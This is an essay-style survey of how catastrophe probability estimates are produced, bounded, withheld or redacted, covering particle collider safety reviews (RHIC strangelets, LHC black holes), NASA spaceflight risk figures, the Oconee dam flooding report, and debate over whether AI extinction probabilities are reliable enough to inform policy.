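# Published and withheld estimates of catastrophe in high-stakes technology projects

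## What a catastrophe estimate is, and how it can be absent from the public record

A catastrophe estimate is a stated probability, or range of probabilities, that a project will cause a specified very large harm in a specified period. Disputes over who should produce these estimates, and who should see them, arise in projects with a small chance of doing enormous damage, such as particle colliders, nuclear power stations, research on dangerous pathogens, and the development of the most capable AI systems. They also arise in spaceflight, where the harm is smaller (the loss of a vehicle and its crew) but engineers have argued over the same kind of number since the Apollo programme. The organisations running these projects usually publish a safety assessment, in which they, or reviewers they appoint, argue that the project is safe enough to proceed. These assessments often contain no catastrophe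 estimate.

### The parts of an estimate

The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* takes its working definition of risk from Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 split the question "What is the risk?" into what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what follows if it does. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, says in its *Level 3 PRA Project* that modern practice adds an analysis of uncertainty. A catastrophe estimate therefore has four parts: the harm, the period, the probability and the conditions assumed.

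Risk estimates for a particle collider show why all four matter. Around 1999 physicists considered whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven in New York State, might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of exotic matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, examined the figures that two groups offered in reply. Dar and colleagues put the probability of a rapid destruction of the Earth, over the machine's ten-year run, below 2 in 100 million. Their figure for a slow destruction, completed some time in the next billion years, was a hundred times higher. They also wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Kent points out that this is wrong, because 500 million years is 50 million ten-year runs, and over that many runs the upper bound of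 2 in 100 million rises to 1, which excludes nothing. The other group, Busza and colleagues, kept the harm and the period fixed and varied only their assumptions about how strangelets form. Their figures ran from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000.

Readers most easily overlook the conditions attached to an estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that an expert who calculates a probability is giving the probability assuming the argument is sound. The theory, model or arithmetic may be wrong, and where such an argument failure is much more likely than the catastrophe itself, the calculated figure is suspect.

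### Estimates, bounds and words

Both groups of physicists gave an upper bound, a value they argued the probability does not exceed. Such a bound is inferred from the fact that a catastrophe has not happened. The Moon has survived 4.5 billion years of cosmic ray strikes, which it probably would not have done if the danger were greater than a certain size. Kent stresses that this leaves the actual probability open. It could be zero, and on current theory it is. A best estimate, by contrast, is someone's judgment of the actual probability. Kent advises readers of a bound to ask whether they would go ahead if they knew the probability was exactly that high. His companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, adds that no bound follows from data alone, so nobody can be surer of the bound than of the hypotheses used to derive it.

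A best estimate can have a weaker basis than a bound. Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the first bomb test if the chance of a global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent could find no calculation that could have produced the figure. He asked the physicist Hans Bethe about it through an intermediary, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up.

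A target for risk is also different from an estimate of it. After the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, NASA's chief engineer told a congressional committee that the real risk of a catastrophic launch failure would be 1 in 100,000, "and that is our design objective", according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989). Richard Feynman found the same ambiguity while writing his appendix to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. NASA officials had argued that the Shuttle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it carried people, and he could not tell whether they meant that the probability was that high or that it ought to be.

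A verbal rating gives the level of risk in words, such as "very low". Some organisations attach numbers to the words. In a 1985 NASA safety analysis, "remote" meant 1 in 100,000. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a US intelligence directive under which "unlikely" to "improbable" covers 20 to 45 percent. Without such definitions, readers supply their own numbers, which vary widely.

Expected deaths are the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Suppose a hypothetical laboratory shows that the chance of its experiment killing all 8 billion people alive is at most 1 in 10 million. That bound allows up to 800 expected deaths. The most likely number of deaths is by far zero, and the true expectation may be far below 800. But the multiplication shows that the bound alone does not make the danger negligible, which is easy to miss when the risk is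 stated only as "1 in 10 million". Kent defends the multiplication because society treats the loss of many lives as at least proportionately worse than the loss of one, and he suggests people ask whether they would approve an experiment that was certain to kill the expected number. Alvaro de Rújula, who led a CERN safety panel, called it "absurd" to multiply a bound by the world's population. He was right that the result is not a forecast, but Kent was using it to test whether the bound is reassuring, and the calculation is legitimate for that purpose.

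### Two ways of arguing that something is safe

A probabilistic risk assessment breaks an accident into a chain of failures, gives each a probability and combines them. Analysts begin by specifying the hazard they want to prevent, according to the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*. For a reactor, they may estimate only the frequency of core damage (Level 1), go on to the frequency of radioactive releases (Level 2), or continue to the consequences for people outside the plant (Level 3). The Oconee nuclear station in South Carolina, downstream of the Jocassee Dam, is a simple example. In *Screening Analysis Report for the Proposed Generic Issue on Flooding*, Perkins, Bensi and colleagues (2011) cite figures from the station's owner, Duke Energy: a 1.3 in 100,000 chance each year that the dam fails, and a 7 in a million chance each year that the resulting flood damages a reactor core.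 Dividing the second figure by the first puts the chance that a dam failure would damage a core at slightly more than even. Duke's dam figure left out failures caused by earthquakes or by water flowing over the top, so the core damage estimate covers only dam failures from other causes, and quoting it without that condition misstates it.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Carmakers, hospitals and managers of high-rise buildings use them, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recounts, and researchers now propose them for AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: an argument, evidence for it, an objective and a scope. The objective has to concern outcomes, so engineers must show that the system is safe enough, not only that they followed a standard or ran the best available tests. A safety case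 may use a probabilistic risk assessment as evidence, but the definition doesn't require a probability, so a developer can publish a complete safety case without giving a catastrophe estimate.

### Five forms of absence

Sometimes an estimate is absent because nobody made one. NASA decided early in the Shuttle programme not to use probabilities in the design because, according to its 1985 safety analysis, verifying them would have taken an impractical amount of testing.

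Sometimes an organisation produced an estimate and withheld it. During Apollo, NASA hired General Electric to calculate the chance of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home. The answer was "less than 5 percent". Haggai Cohen, a former deputy chief engineer, told IEEE Spectrum that the NASA Administrator, who thought the numbers could do irreparable harm if they became public, disbanded the effort.

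Other public statements about risk give a verbal description or a bound in place of a probability estimate. Before Artemis II, a crewed flight around the Moon, the NASA manager John Honeycutt said the chance that the mission would not go exactly as planned was probably higher than 1 in 50 and probably lower than 1 in 2. He said his team was being careful not to "lay probabilistic numbers on the table" with so little data, according to Space.com's *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*. In its reports on the Large Hadron Collider, CERN argues that there is no danger. AI developers tend to use verbal ratings in their risk reports, which are periodic public assessments of catastrophic risk from their models.

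A number can also be blacked out in a published document. In the public version of the Oconee flooding report, the NRC's estimate of the yearly chance of the dam failing is blacked out, while Duke's lower estimate is legible in the same passage. HuffPost, which obtained a leaked copy in 2012, gave the missing figure as about 1 in 3,600 a year, or roughly 1 in 163 over the 22 years then left on the plant's licence. If a dam failure is as likely to damage a core as Duke assumed, the NRC figure raises the yearly chance of core damage from 7 in a million to about 150 in a million. A letter in the NRC's released files gives the same order of magnitude. The blacked-out number is only one input to a catastrophe estimate, but it is the input on which the NRC and Duke disagreed by a factor of about twenty.

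Finally, the number may go only to a regulator. Clear examples are hard to find because outsiders seldom learn that such a number exists, but Duke's filings on Oconee are close to one. In 2008 the company gave the NRC a worst-case timeline, though not a probability, in which core damage began eight to nine hours after the dam broke and the containment failed after 59 to 68 hours. The NRC removed the timeline from the public report, and readers learned of it through the leak.

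### Never made, or held back

Outsiders can reasonably ask for different things depending on whether an estimate was withheld or never made. The owner of a withheld estimate can release it, or an employee can leak it. If no estimate was made, someone has to do the analysis, and by then the data for it may be gone. NASA's engineers kept no running record of how long Shuttle components had been in use, partly because of the cost, and when the agency adopted probabilistic methods after *Challenger*, it lacked the data those methods require.

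Suppressing estimates can also lead an organization to stop making them. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (Jones, 2021) argues that NASA dropped numerical analysis during Apollo to avoid alarming the public, and then designed the Shuttle without it. Managers came to believe in an accident rate of 1 in 100,000, but an assessment after the loss of *Challenger* put it at roughly 1 in 100. Cohen's recollection supports the link. He said that NASA "studiously stayed away" from such assessments as a result of the General Electric episode. There were other motives besides fear of publicity. Will Willoughby, who ran reliability and safety for Apollo, thought statistics had no place in engineering, and the 1985 authors pointed to the burden of testing. All three motives seem to have played a part, but the testimony is too thin to say how much each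 contributed.

An outsider with only the published documents usually has even weaker evidence, and the absence of a number does not show that anyone concealed one. The analysts may have concluded that their work does not yield a probability. The wartime study of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere ruled the event out, and Bethe thought no meaningful statement about odds could be drawn from it. An estimate may also exist without the searcher finding it. The person whose letter is in the NRC's files complained that after six years the agency had no accurate risk model of Oconee that took account of the dam, but acknowledged that one might exist and that he or she had "merely not located" it. A number missing from one document may also be public in another. By 2017 the NRC had released its staff's study of the dam's failure rate with only a diagram removed, while the agency's screening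 report stayed blacked out.

Showing that an estimate was concealed requires positive evidence, such as a contract for the study, a blank in the text or a witness. Even then, the motive can remain in dispute. Richard Perkins, the flooding report's lead author, and the NRC agreed that the agency had withheld material in the report, but they disagreed about why. Perkins complained to the NRC's inspector general that staff had removed safety information because it would embarrass the agency. The NRC replied that it had acted on security grounds and had consulted the Department of Homeland Security, among others.

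### The questions that divide the parties

The oldest disagreement is over whether anyone can produce a meaningful estimate. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, doubts it for experiments at the edge of physics. The calculation may require knowledge that the experiment is meant to supply, and when the calculated probability is tiny, the chance of an error in the calculation is many times larger. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) presents the opposing case that risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert judgment, and have no alternative because doing nothing is also a choice. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Johnson's strongest objection concerns very small calculated probabilities, while *Big Bang, Low Bar* is about AI, where the proposed probabilities are much larger.

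People who accept that a risk can be estimated may still disagree about whether publishing the estimate does harm. The Apollo administrator feared that publishing one would harm his programme. Benjamin Buchbinder, who managed NASA's risk programme after *Challenger*, valued probabilistic analysis for revealing a system's weak points, but he conceded that large uncertainties are "no comfort to the poor decision-maker" who wants to know whether the thing is safe enough. Kent, by contrast, warned that scientists who call a risk low without comparing it to a threshold agreed beforehand may look as though they are defending a decision already taken, and that their institutions lose trust as a result.

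Someone who thinks an estimate is sound and useful can still believe that only a regulator, or a reviewer bound by confidentiality, is entitled to see it. Perkins, writing to HuffPost about the dam, asked whether such an arrangement could last indefinitely or until a particular plant retired.

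## No number because the danger is ruled out: the particle colliders

Some physicists would say that a particle collider has no catastrophe estimate to publish or withhold, because there is nothing to estimate. A probability describes uncertainty about what could happen. If well-tested physics rules out a disaster, publishing a tiny number wrongly suggests that someone found a small chance of it. Hans Bethe took this view of the wartime fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

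The view is strongest for upper bounds. Physicists can bound the probability of almost any imagined disaster by counting how often the same conditions have occurred in nature without harm, so the bound depends heavily on how many such cases they can count. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the safety review by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, gives a bound of 2 in 10³⁶ for one disaster and 1 in 100,000 for another. The bounds differ because the physicists had far more natural collisions to count for the first disaster, not because the second is 10³⁰ times more likely. A member of the public who took "1 in 100,000" for the chance of losing the planet would be mistaken.

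### Counting nature's collisions

The counting argument starts from cosmic rays, which are fast nuclei that strike the Moon, the stars and each other. When a nucleus hits a stationary target, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward, so a cosmic ray needs far more energy than a collider beam to produce an equally violent collision. RHIC's beams each carry 100 GeV per nucleon (a proton or neutron), and a cosmic ray needs about 20,000 GeV per nucleon to match them against a stationary target. Physicists estimate how many collisions at least that violent have happened in places they can observe. If each had a probability p of starting a disaster, N of them should have started about Np disasters. Since astronomers see none, p is probably not much greater than 1/N. Multiplying 1/N by the number of collisions planned for the machine gives a rough upper limit on the probability that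 the whole project causes a disaster.

The simplest application is to vacuum decay, the idea that empty space might be in an unstable state and that a violent enough collision could tip it into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Piet Hut and Martin Rees calculated in 1983 that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had taken place in the part of the universe close enough for their effects to have reached us by now. RHIC was due to produce 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, and dividing that by 10⁴⁷ gives 2 in 10³⁶. Hut and Rees's count uses iron nuclei, whereas RHIC collides gold. Counting only nuclei about as heavy as gold, Jaffe and colleagues get 2 in 10²⁶.

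*Is a doomsday catastrophe likely?* (2005), by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, describes a flaw in this calculation. If vacuum decay had reached the Earth, nobody would be here to do the counting, so people will always find that they have survived, however dangerous the universe is. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by using the date at which the Earth formed, and found that natural disasters of this kind strike a given place at most about once in a billion years. This is still reassuring, but much less so than the raw count. The problem largely doesn't affect evidence from distant stars, because people would be here to notice them disappearing.

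The danger from strangelets is harder to rule out. Jaffe and colleagues list four conditions that would all have to hold for one to be dangerous: strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small pieces would have to last long enough to matter, the stable form would have to be negatively charged, and a heavy-ion collision would have to be able to make a piece. A negative strangelet would attract positively charged nuclei and grow, while a positive one would collect electrons and sit in the wall of the machine like an unusual atom. They thought each condition was unlikely, especially the last, because a hot collision is a poor place to assemble something fragile.

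They also looked for empirical evidence on the Moon, which has iron in its rock and no atmosphere to shield it. Over 5 billion years, about 10²⁸ fast iron nuclei have hit iron on its surface. But a strangelet made there would be moving quickly through the ground and might break up before it came to rest. At RHIC two beams meet head-on with equal momentum, so a strangelet might emerge nearly at rest, survive, and start to grow. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, estimated that the Moon's survival limits the probability of disaster to about 1 in 1,000 for five years of running. They then considered the worst case, in which collisions produce only strangelets that move slowly relative to the colliding pair, and the Moon's survival gives no useful limit.

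Dar and colleagues looked instead at head-on collisions in nature. Two cosmic rays occasionally collide in space with nearly equal and opposite momentum, much as RHIC's beams do. A slow strangelet produced this way would drift in interstellar gas and end up inside a star when the gas collapsed. The star would then turn into strange matter, releasing more energy than a supernova. Astronomers see fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and they would have noticed if a new kind had raised that rate by half. From this, Dar and colleagues derived a limit of 1 in 10¹⁹ per collision. The bound quoted earlier, 2 in 100 million over RHIC's planned lifetime, doesn't appear in their paper. Jaffe and colleagues calculated it from the per-collision limit in the revised version of their review.

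The bound depends on how fast a strangelet can travel and still survive hitting another nucleus. Dar and colleagues assumed a tenth of the speed of light, by analogy with ordinary nuclei, and in their formula the bound is inversely proportional to the cube of that speed. If strangelets were fragile enough to break up at a hundredth of the speed of light, the bound over RHIC's lifetime would rise a thousandfold to about 1 in 50,000. Jaffe and colleagues thought Dar's group had been far too cautious. If iron is nearly as good as gold at making strangelets, and lower energies are at least as good as RHIC's, the same supernovae give a bound below 1 in 10²¹. The published bounds therefore differ by thirteen orders of magnitude, though both groups used the same astronomical evidence and thought a disaster wildly implausible.

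### A "comfortable margin"

The Brookhaven review began with a letter to a magazine. In July 1999 the physicist Frank Wilczek replied in *Scientific American* to a reader worried about black holes. He mentioned strangelets and compared them to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but a surge of press enquiries followed (Johnson, 2016, *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*). Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, then appointed Wilczek and three other physicists to review the danger. They finished by the end of September and saw no reason to delay the machine.

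In this first version they expressed the lunar evidence as a count of strangelets, not as a probability. They supposed that RHIC would make one dangerous strangelet in its lifetime, and calculated how many should then have survived on the Moon. For two of the four sets of collisions they considered, the answers were 10,000 and 50,000. They wrote that these still left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent converted the counts into bounds on the risk at RHIC by calculating how small it would have to be for the expected number of strangelets on the Moon to fall to one.

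| Collisions counted on the Moon | Survivors expected if RHIC made one (1999) | Bound implied by that count | Bound in the revised review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 5 billion | 2 in 10 billion | 2 in 100 billion |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, lower energy | 50,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 2 in 1 million |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, RHIC energy | 0.1 | none | none |

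The weakest bound the reviewers called comfortable was therefore about 1 in 10,000. The journal version of Kent's critique gave it as 2 in 10,000, an error Kent corrected in 2015 after the legal scholar Eric Johnson queried it. The correction makes little difference to the argument. Neither number is an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and neither appears in the 1999 review. Kent inferred the figure from a count produced by physicists who thought the true risk was immeasurably small.

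Kent guesses at why careful physicists described such a bound as comfortable. If RHIC were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 of them on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. Its survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against near-certain disaster. But if RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, cosmic rays should have made only about one dangerous strangelet on the Moon. The Moon would then have had a 37 percent chance of surviving, so its survival would not be surprising. The reviewers may have ruled out only near-certain disaster and felt that they had shown much more.

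A second remark in the 1999 version supports Kent's guess. The reviewers described Dar's limit as a factor of 10⁸ below "the value required for the safety of RHIC", but that value is the one at which we would expect RHIC to make a dangerous strangelet, which nobody would normally call safe. Dar's group made a similar mistake when they wrote that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years.

After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven group rewrote their review. They refined the lunar calculation, which tightened the bounds tenfold, and removed the remark about a comfortable margin. They now wrote that they did not try to decide what bound would be acceptable, "nor do we attempt a 'risk analysis'", meaning they did not weigh the probability of a disaster against its severity. They also conceded that on worst-case assumptions there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit". For example,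 a strangelet that decayed after more than a ten-millionth of a second might last long enough to do damage at RHIC but vanish in space long before it reached a star.

Kent found further loopholes. According to the revised review, the lunar limits fail only if one assumes a bizarre pattern of strangelet speeds. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he points out that they also fail, whatever the speeds, if only collisions between two gold-like nuclei produce dangerous strangelets in any number. He also suggests that a strangelet drifting through space might become harmless by absorbing hydrogen, the main element it would meet there, while one on Earth would meet heavier nuclei and keep growing. He offered these ideas as a devil's advocate and did not claim that any was likely.

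Jaffe and colleagues answered this kind of objection well. They wrote that a loophole in a bound does not make a dangerous strangelet more likely. It removes one piece of evidence against the disaster but leaves the theoretical reasons intact. They also thought that earlier, lower-energy machines were more likely than RHIC to make strangelets, and those machines had already run without incident. The physics in this answer is right, but in 1999 they had presented the cosmic-ray evidence as ample reassurance on its own, and in the revised version they rested the case on theory. Anyone who had accepted the first version because it did not depend on strangelet theory had lost their reason for doing so.

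Few people outside physics would have noticed the change. According to Kent, the US government had relied partly on the original review when it authorised RHIC, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek authorisation again or to draw public attention to the revision. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the unrevised version.

### Black holes, and a gap in the argument

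Jaffe and colleagues spent much less time on black holes. They compared the strength of gravity in a RHIC collision with the strength needed to form a black hole and got a ratio of 10⁻²², so small that they saw no point in refining it. This margin of 22 orders of magnitude depended on a single assumption, that gravity at very short distances follows the same law as gravity between planets. In theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity may be far stronger at short range, and in 2001 Steven Giddings and Scott Thomas argued that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), then under construction at CERN in Geneva, might produce black holes in large numbers. Johnson notes that advances in string theory had undermined Wilczek's reasons for thinking that present-day machines could not make them. This didn't make RHIC dangerous, since its energy was still too low in most such theories.

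At CERN, then, the question was what a black hole would do once it existed. In theory, it would disappear almost at once through Hawking radiation, a process predicted by quantum theory in which black holes lose mass. CERN's first safety group relied on this in 2003, in *Study of Potentially Dangerous Events During Heavy-Ion Collisions at the LHC*. Most physicists think the prediction is very secure, but nobody has observed the radiation from a black hole, and critics asked what would happen if the prediction were wrong.

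Cosmic rays seem to provide an answer for the LHC too. The LHC was designed to collide protons at 14 TeV, and a cosmic ray needs an energy of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match this when it hits a stationary proton. CERN's second safety group, John Ellis and four colleagues, calculated in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays of at least that energy had struck the Earth since it formed. By their estimate, the collisions on Earth alone were equivalent to running the LHC's whole experimental programme about a hundred thousand times.

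The gap comes from momentum, as it did with the strangelets on the Moon. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would carry the cosmic ray's momentum and move at nearly the speed of light. If it had an electric charge, it would drag on the matter around it and stop inside the Earth, so the Earth's survival is good evidence against dangerous charged black holes. A neutral one, far smaller than a nucleus, could go straight through the planet and absorb hardly anything. In the LHC, the momenta of the two beams cancel, so a small fraction of the black holes might leave the collision at less than the Earth's escape velocity of 11 kilometres a second and be held here by gravity. The Earth's long survival is therefore little evidence about slow, neutral, stable black holes, which are the ones that might be dangerous.

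Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist, set out to close this gap in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). They assumed, against the theoretical consensus, that the LHC would make black holes and that these would never evaporate. Then they calculated how fast a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow under a wide range of theories with extra dimensions. In some of these theories, it would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before the black hole noticeably affected the Earth, but in others it would grow faster.

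Giddings and Mangano turned to stars dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. A white dwarf, the remnant of a star like the Sun, packs roughly the Sun's mass into a body the size of the Earth. If a black hole could consume the Earth within a few billion years, it would consume a white dwarf much faster once it stopped inside, because much more matter would be within reach. Cosmic rays should have been making black holes on white dwarfs for as long as those stars have existed. Giddings and Mangano needed white dwarfs massive enough to stop a black hole, old enough to have collected one, and only weakly magnetic, because a strong field reduces a cosmic ray's energy before it lands. They identified eight that fit, all still shining long after a dangerous black hole should have destroyed them. Neutron stars, which are denser still, provided a second test. Their magnetic fields are too strong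 for cosmic rays to reach them directly at full energy, so Giddings and Mangano considered black holes that form on a companion star and fly into the neutron star.

This is a much better argument than the one about the Moon, because the growth rate that would make a black hole dangerous to the Earth would also make it fatal to a white dwarf. Changing the black hole's assumed properties so that white dwarfs survive therefore tends to make the Earth safe as well. The argument still depends on the ages of the stars and on the number and composition of the most energetic cosmic rays. Composition matters because a heavy nucleus spreads its energy over many nucleons, so its collisions are less violent than those of a proton with the same energy. The calculation also covers only the kinds of growth that were modelled.

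Rainer Plaga, a German astrophysicist, challenged the last of these premises within weeks. In *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes produced at particle colliders* (2008), he described a black hole that evaporates, but slowly at first. As it absorbs matter, it emits powerful Hawking radiation, which could cause a catastrophe without the black hole swallowing the planet. He argued that white dwarfs and neutron stars would survive such an object, so their survival is not evidence against it, and he proposed precautions for running the collider. Giddings and Mangano replied in a short note that his scenario was inconsistent, but Plaga kept his claim in later versions of his paper. If the reply is correct, as it appears to be, his scenario does not undermine the exclusion. A critic would have to find a kind of black hole that the stellar argument does not cover,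 as Plaga tried to do. The LHC has been colliding protons at high energy since 2010, and its experiments have searched for black holes without finding any.

None of these papers estimates the probability of a catastrophe from black holes at the LHC. Giddings and Mangano could not have derived a probability from their results, because they conclude that dangerous black holes are incompatible with the existence of certain stars. Turning that conclusion into a probability would require estimating the chance that their argument is wrong.

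### Saying that the probability is zero

In "Crash Course", published in *The New Yorker* on May 14, 2007, Elizabeth Kolbert reported a conversation with Jos Engelen, CERN's chief scientific officer. He told her that CERN officials were now instructed to say that the probability of the machine destroying the world was zero, rather than very small.

The defence of this policy is that scientists and the public mean different things by a very small probability. Quantum theory gives a non-zero probability to many absurd events, and a physicist who calls a disaster "extremely unlikely" may only be following a professional habit of not calling anything impossible. A listener hears that there is a danger, that experts have measured it, and that they propose to go ahead anyway. Jaffe and colleagues point out that no limit on the risk is possible if one allows arbitrarily bad physics in pursuit of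 a worst case, so the failure to prove a probability of zero is not evidence of danger. The argument of Dar and colleagues, for example, would fail if strangelets were stable only up to about the mass of the Earth, because stars could then contain strange cores without exploding. But this would require the constants of the theory to be tuned to about one part in 10⁴⁹.

I think the defence works against anyone who treats "not zero" as a warning, but less well as a reason for saying "zero". On current theory the probability of a strangelet disaster may well be exactly zero, as Kent accepts, and an official who said so would be reporting the theory correctly. But the listener wants to know whether the Earth is safe, which also depends on whether the theory is right. The RHIC review's argument about black holes shows that such an assumption can come into question within a few years. An official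 could have avoided frightening anyone with a tiny number by saying, accurately, that physicists know of no way for the disaster to happen, and that stars that would have exploded if it were possible are still there.

Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, finds that the language also grew stronger from the technical work to the public assurances, which he calls "the rise of certitude". Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance" from black holes. Ellis and colleagues, who relied on their analysis, wrote that black holes presented "no conceivable danger". According to Johnson, later statements excluded any possibility of danger.

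The first two phrases are in the documents, and the second is stronger, since a risk too small to matter is still conceivable, and Giddings and Mangano had examined one in a long paper. But CERN's 2003 group had already reported "no basis for any conceivable threat" five years before anyone did the white dwarf calculation, so the wording did not steadily harden. The two 2008 documents came out in the same month, and Mangano co-wrote both. It seems more likely that CERN's safety groups had a customary phrase than that they became more certain as the evidence passed from one group to the next.

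The best reply to Johnson is that the safety group could draw on more arguments than were used in the technical paper. Giddings and Mangano set aside Hawking radiation to test a single line of defence, and Ellis and colleagues could add it back. A disaster would require gravity to be unexpectedly strong at short range, black holes to be neutral and fail to evaporate, and the stellar evidence to be misleading. Considering all of these conditions together justifies stronger wording than considering one alone. I find this persuasive as a defence of a phrase such as "no credible danger", but not of a claim to exclude any possibility of danger, because several lines of defence that each depend on theory can share a mistake, and no amount of observation can establish a probability of exactly zero.

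### Whether CERN held a number back

There is no evidence that CERN made a catastrophe estimate and withheld it. Nobody has produced a commissioned study, a redacted passage or a witness like those for Apollo and the Oconee dam. Engelen's remark is about what officials should say, and he could have made it even if nobody had done a calculation to support the words "very small".

Two theorists in CERN's own theory division, De Rújula and Heinz, published an unflattering figure in a 1999 paper with Dar, in a section on ALICE, the LHC's heavy-ion experiment. Because ALICE's collisions are about thirty times more energetic than RHIC's, fewer cosmic rays match them, and Dar and colleagues found that the safety margin was some 53,000 times smaller. They did not convert this into a probability, but multiplying it out for ten years of running at a similar collision rate gives an upper bound of about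 1 in 1,000. They wrote that it would be advisable to improve on the limit, and that it would tighten by eleven orders of magnitude if iron were as good as lead at making strangelets. The figure is a bound based on worst-case assumptions and tells us almost nothing about the actual risk, but an organisation intent on hiding numbers would probably not have published it under its own name.

The lack of evidence would count for more if someone had been able to compel disclosure. CERN has legal immunity in France and Switzerland, and as of 2009 no court had ruled on the merits of a lawsuit over the LHC, according to Johnson. A federal court in Hawaii dismissed the best-known American case for lack of jurisdiction. Independent experts were also scarce, since CERN says half the world's particle physicists go there for their research.

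A Brookhaven memo of February 2000 to Marburger and a colleague, which Kent cites in a footnote, is the nearest thing to a private discussion of numbers. It discusses whether the strangelet bounds might be acceptable because they compare well with the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Kent says people involved in policy at CERN also discussed this test. The two groups of physicists had already published these bounds.

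## No number because none can be estimated well enough

CERN's physicists thought there was nothing to estimate. Some critics of AI risk estimates instead think that AI might cause a catastrophe, but that nobody knows enough to say how probable that is. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case at length in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), responding to claims such as a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction within a few decades. A government that believed that figure would have to make AI one of its highest priorities, but Narayanan and Kapoor think no government should base policy on it.

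Narayanan and Kapoor's standard is public justification, meaning that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation that reasonable people could accept. If it limits the open release of AI models because of a forecast, the forecaster has to be able to show what the forecast is based on. Narayanan and Kapoor think it could be based on only three things: the frequency of similar events in the past, a theory of the process that would cause the event, or the forecaster's own judgment.

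### Past frequencies, theory and judgment

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of a crash from the records of similar drivers, who make up the reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI differs from car insurance only in degree. Choosing different driver records might change the estimate by 20 percent. Greece leaving the euro had no precedent, but a forecaster could still look at failed negotiations or at countries that had withdrawn from treaties. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

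A good theory can make up for missing precedents, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to estimate how often larger, unobserved ones occur. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would darken the skies and destroy agriculture worldwide. Together these give a usable probability. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers have tried to predict when machines will match people by comparing a computer's computations with a brain's. Narayanan and Kapoor think these predictions rest on much weaker assumptions than the asteroid estimates do, and even a correct prediction would not show whether people could control the machines.

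The remaining basis for an estimate is judgment, and judgments differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38 percent, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. Their written reasons contained much speculation and almost no quantitative modelling.

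Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other questions cannot show whether to trust their estimates of rare events, and support this with a calculation. Suppose one forecaster always gives an event's exact probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree about only 1 percent of events, and each disagreement worsens the second forecaster's score very little. With a floor of ε, the gap between their average scores is about ε² under the logarithmic rule, which scores the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is about ε³ under the Brier rule, which scores the squared error. Random variation in an average of N scores shrinks only as 1/√N, so N has to reach about 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁶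 before the gap can be detected. For a floor of 1 percent, that means about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule or a trillion under the Brier rule.

These enormous numbers apply only if the two forecasters predict different events. If they predict the same events, their scores are identical wherever they agree, so most of the random variation cancels out and about a hundred thousand forecasts would expose the second forecaster under either rule. Only about a thousand of those would be about events with a probability below 1 percent, and an organiser could ask about those alone. Exaggeration of rare risks is therefore hard but not impossible to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor object more convincingly that someone who is good at forecasting elections may have no skill in forecasting an event so unlike an election.

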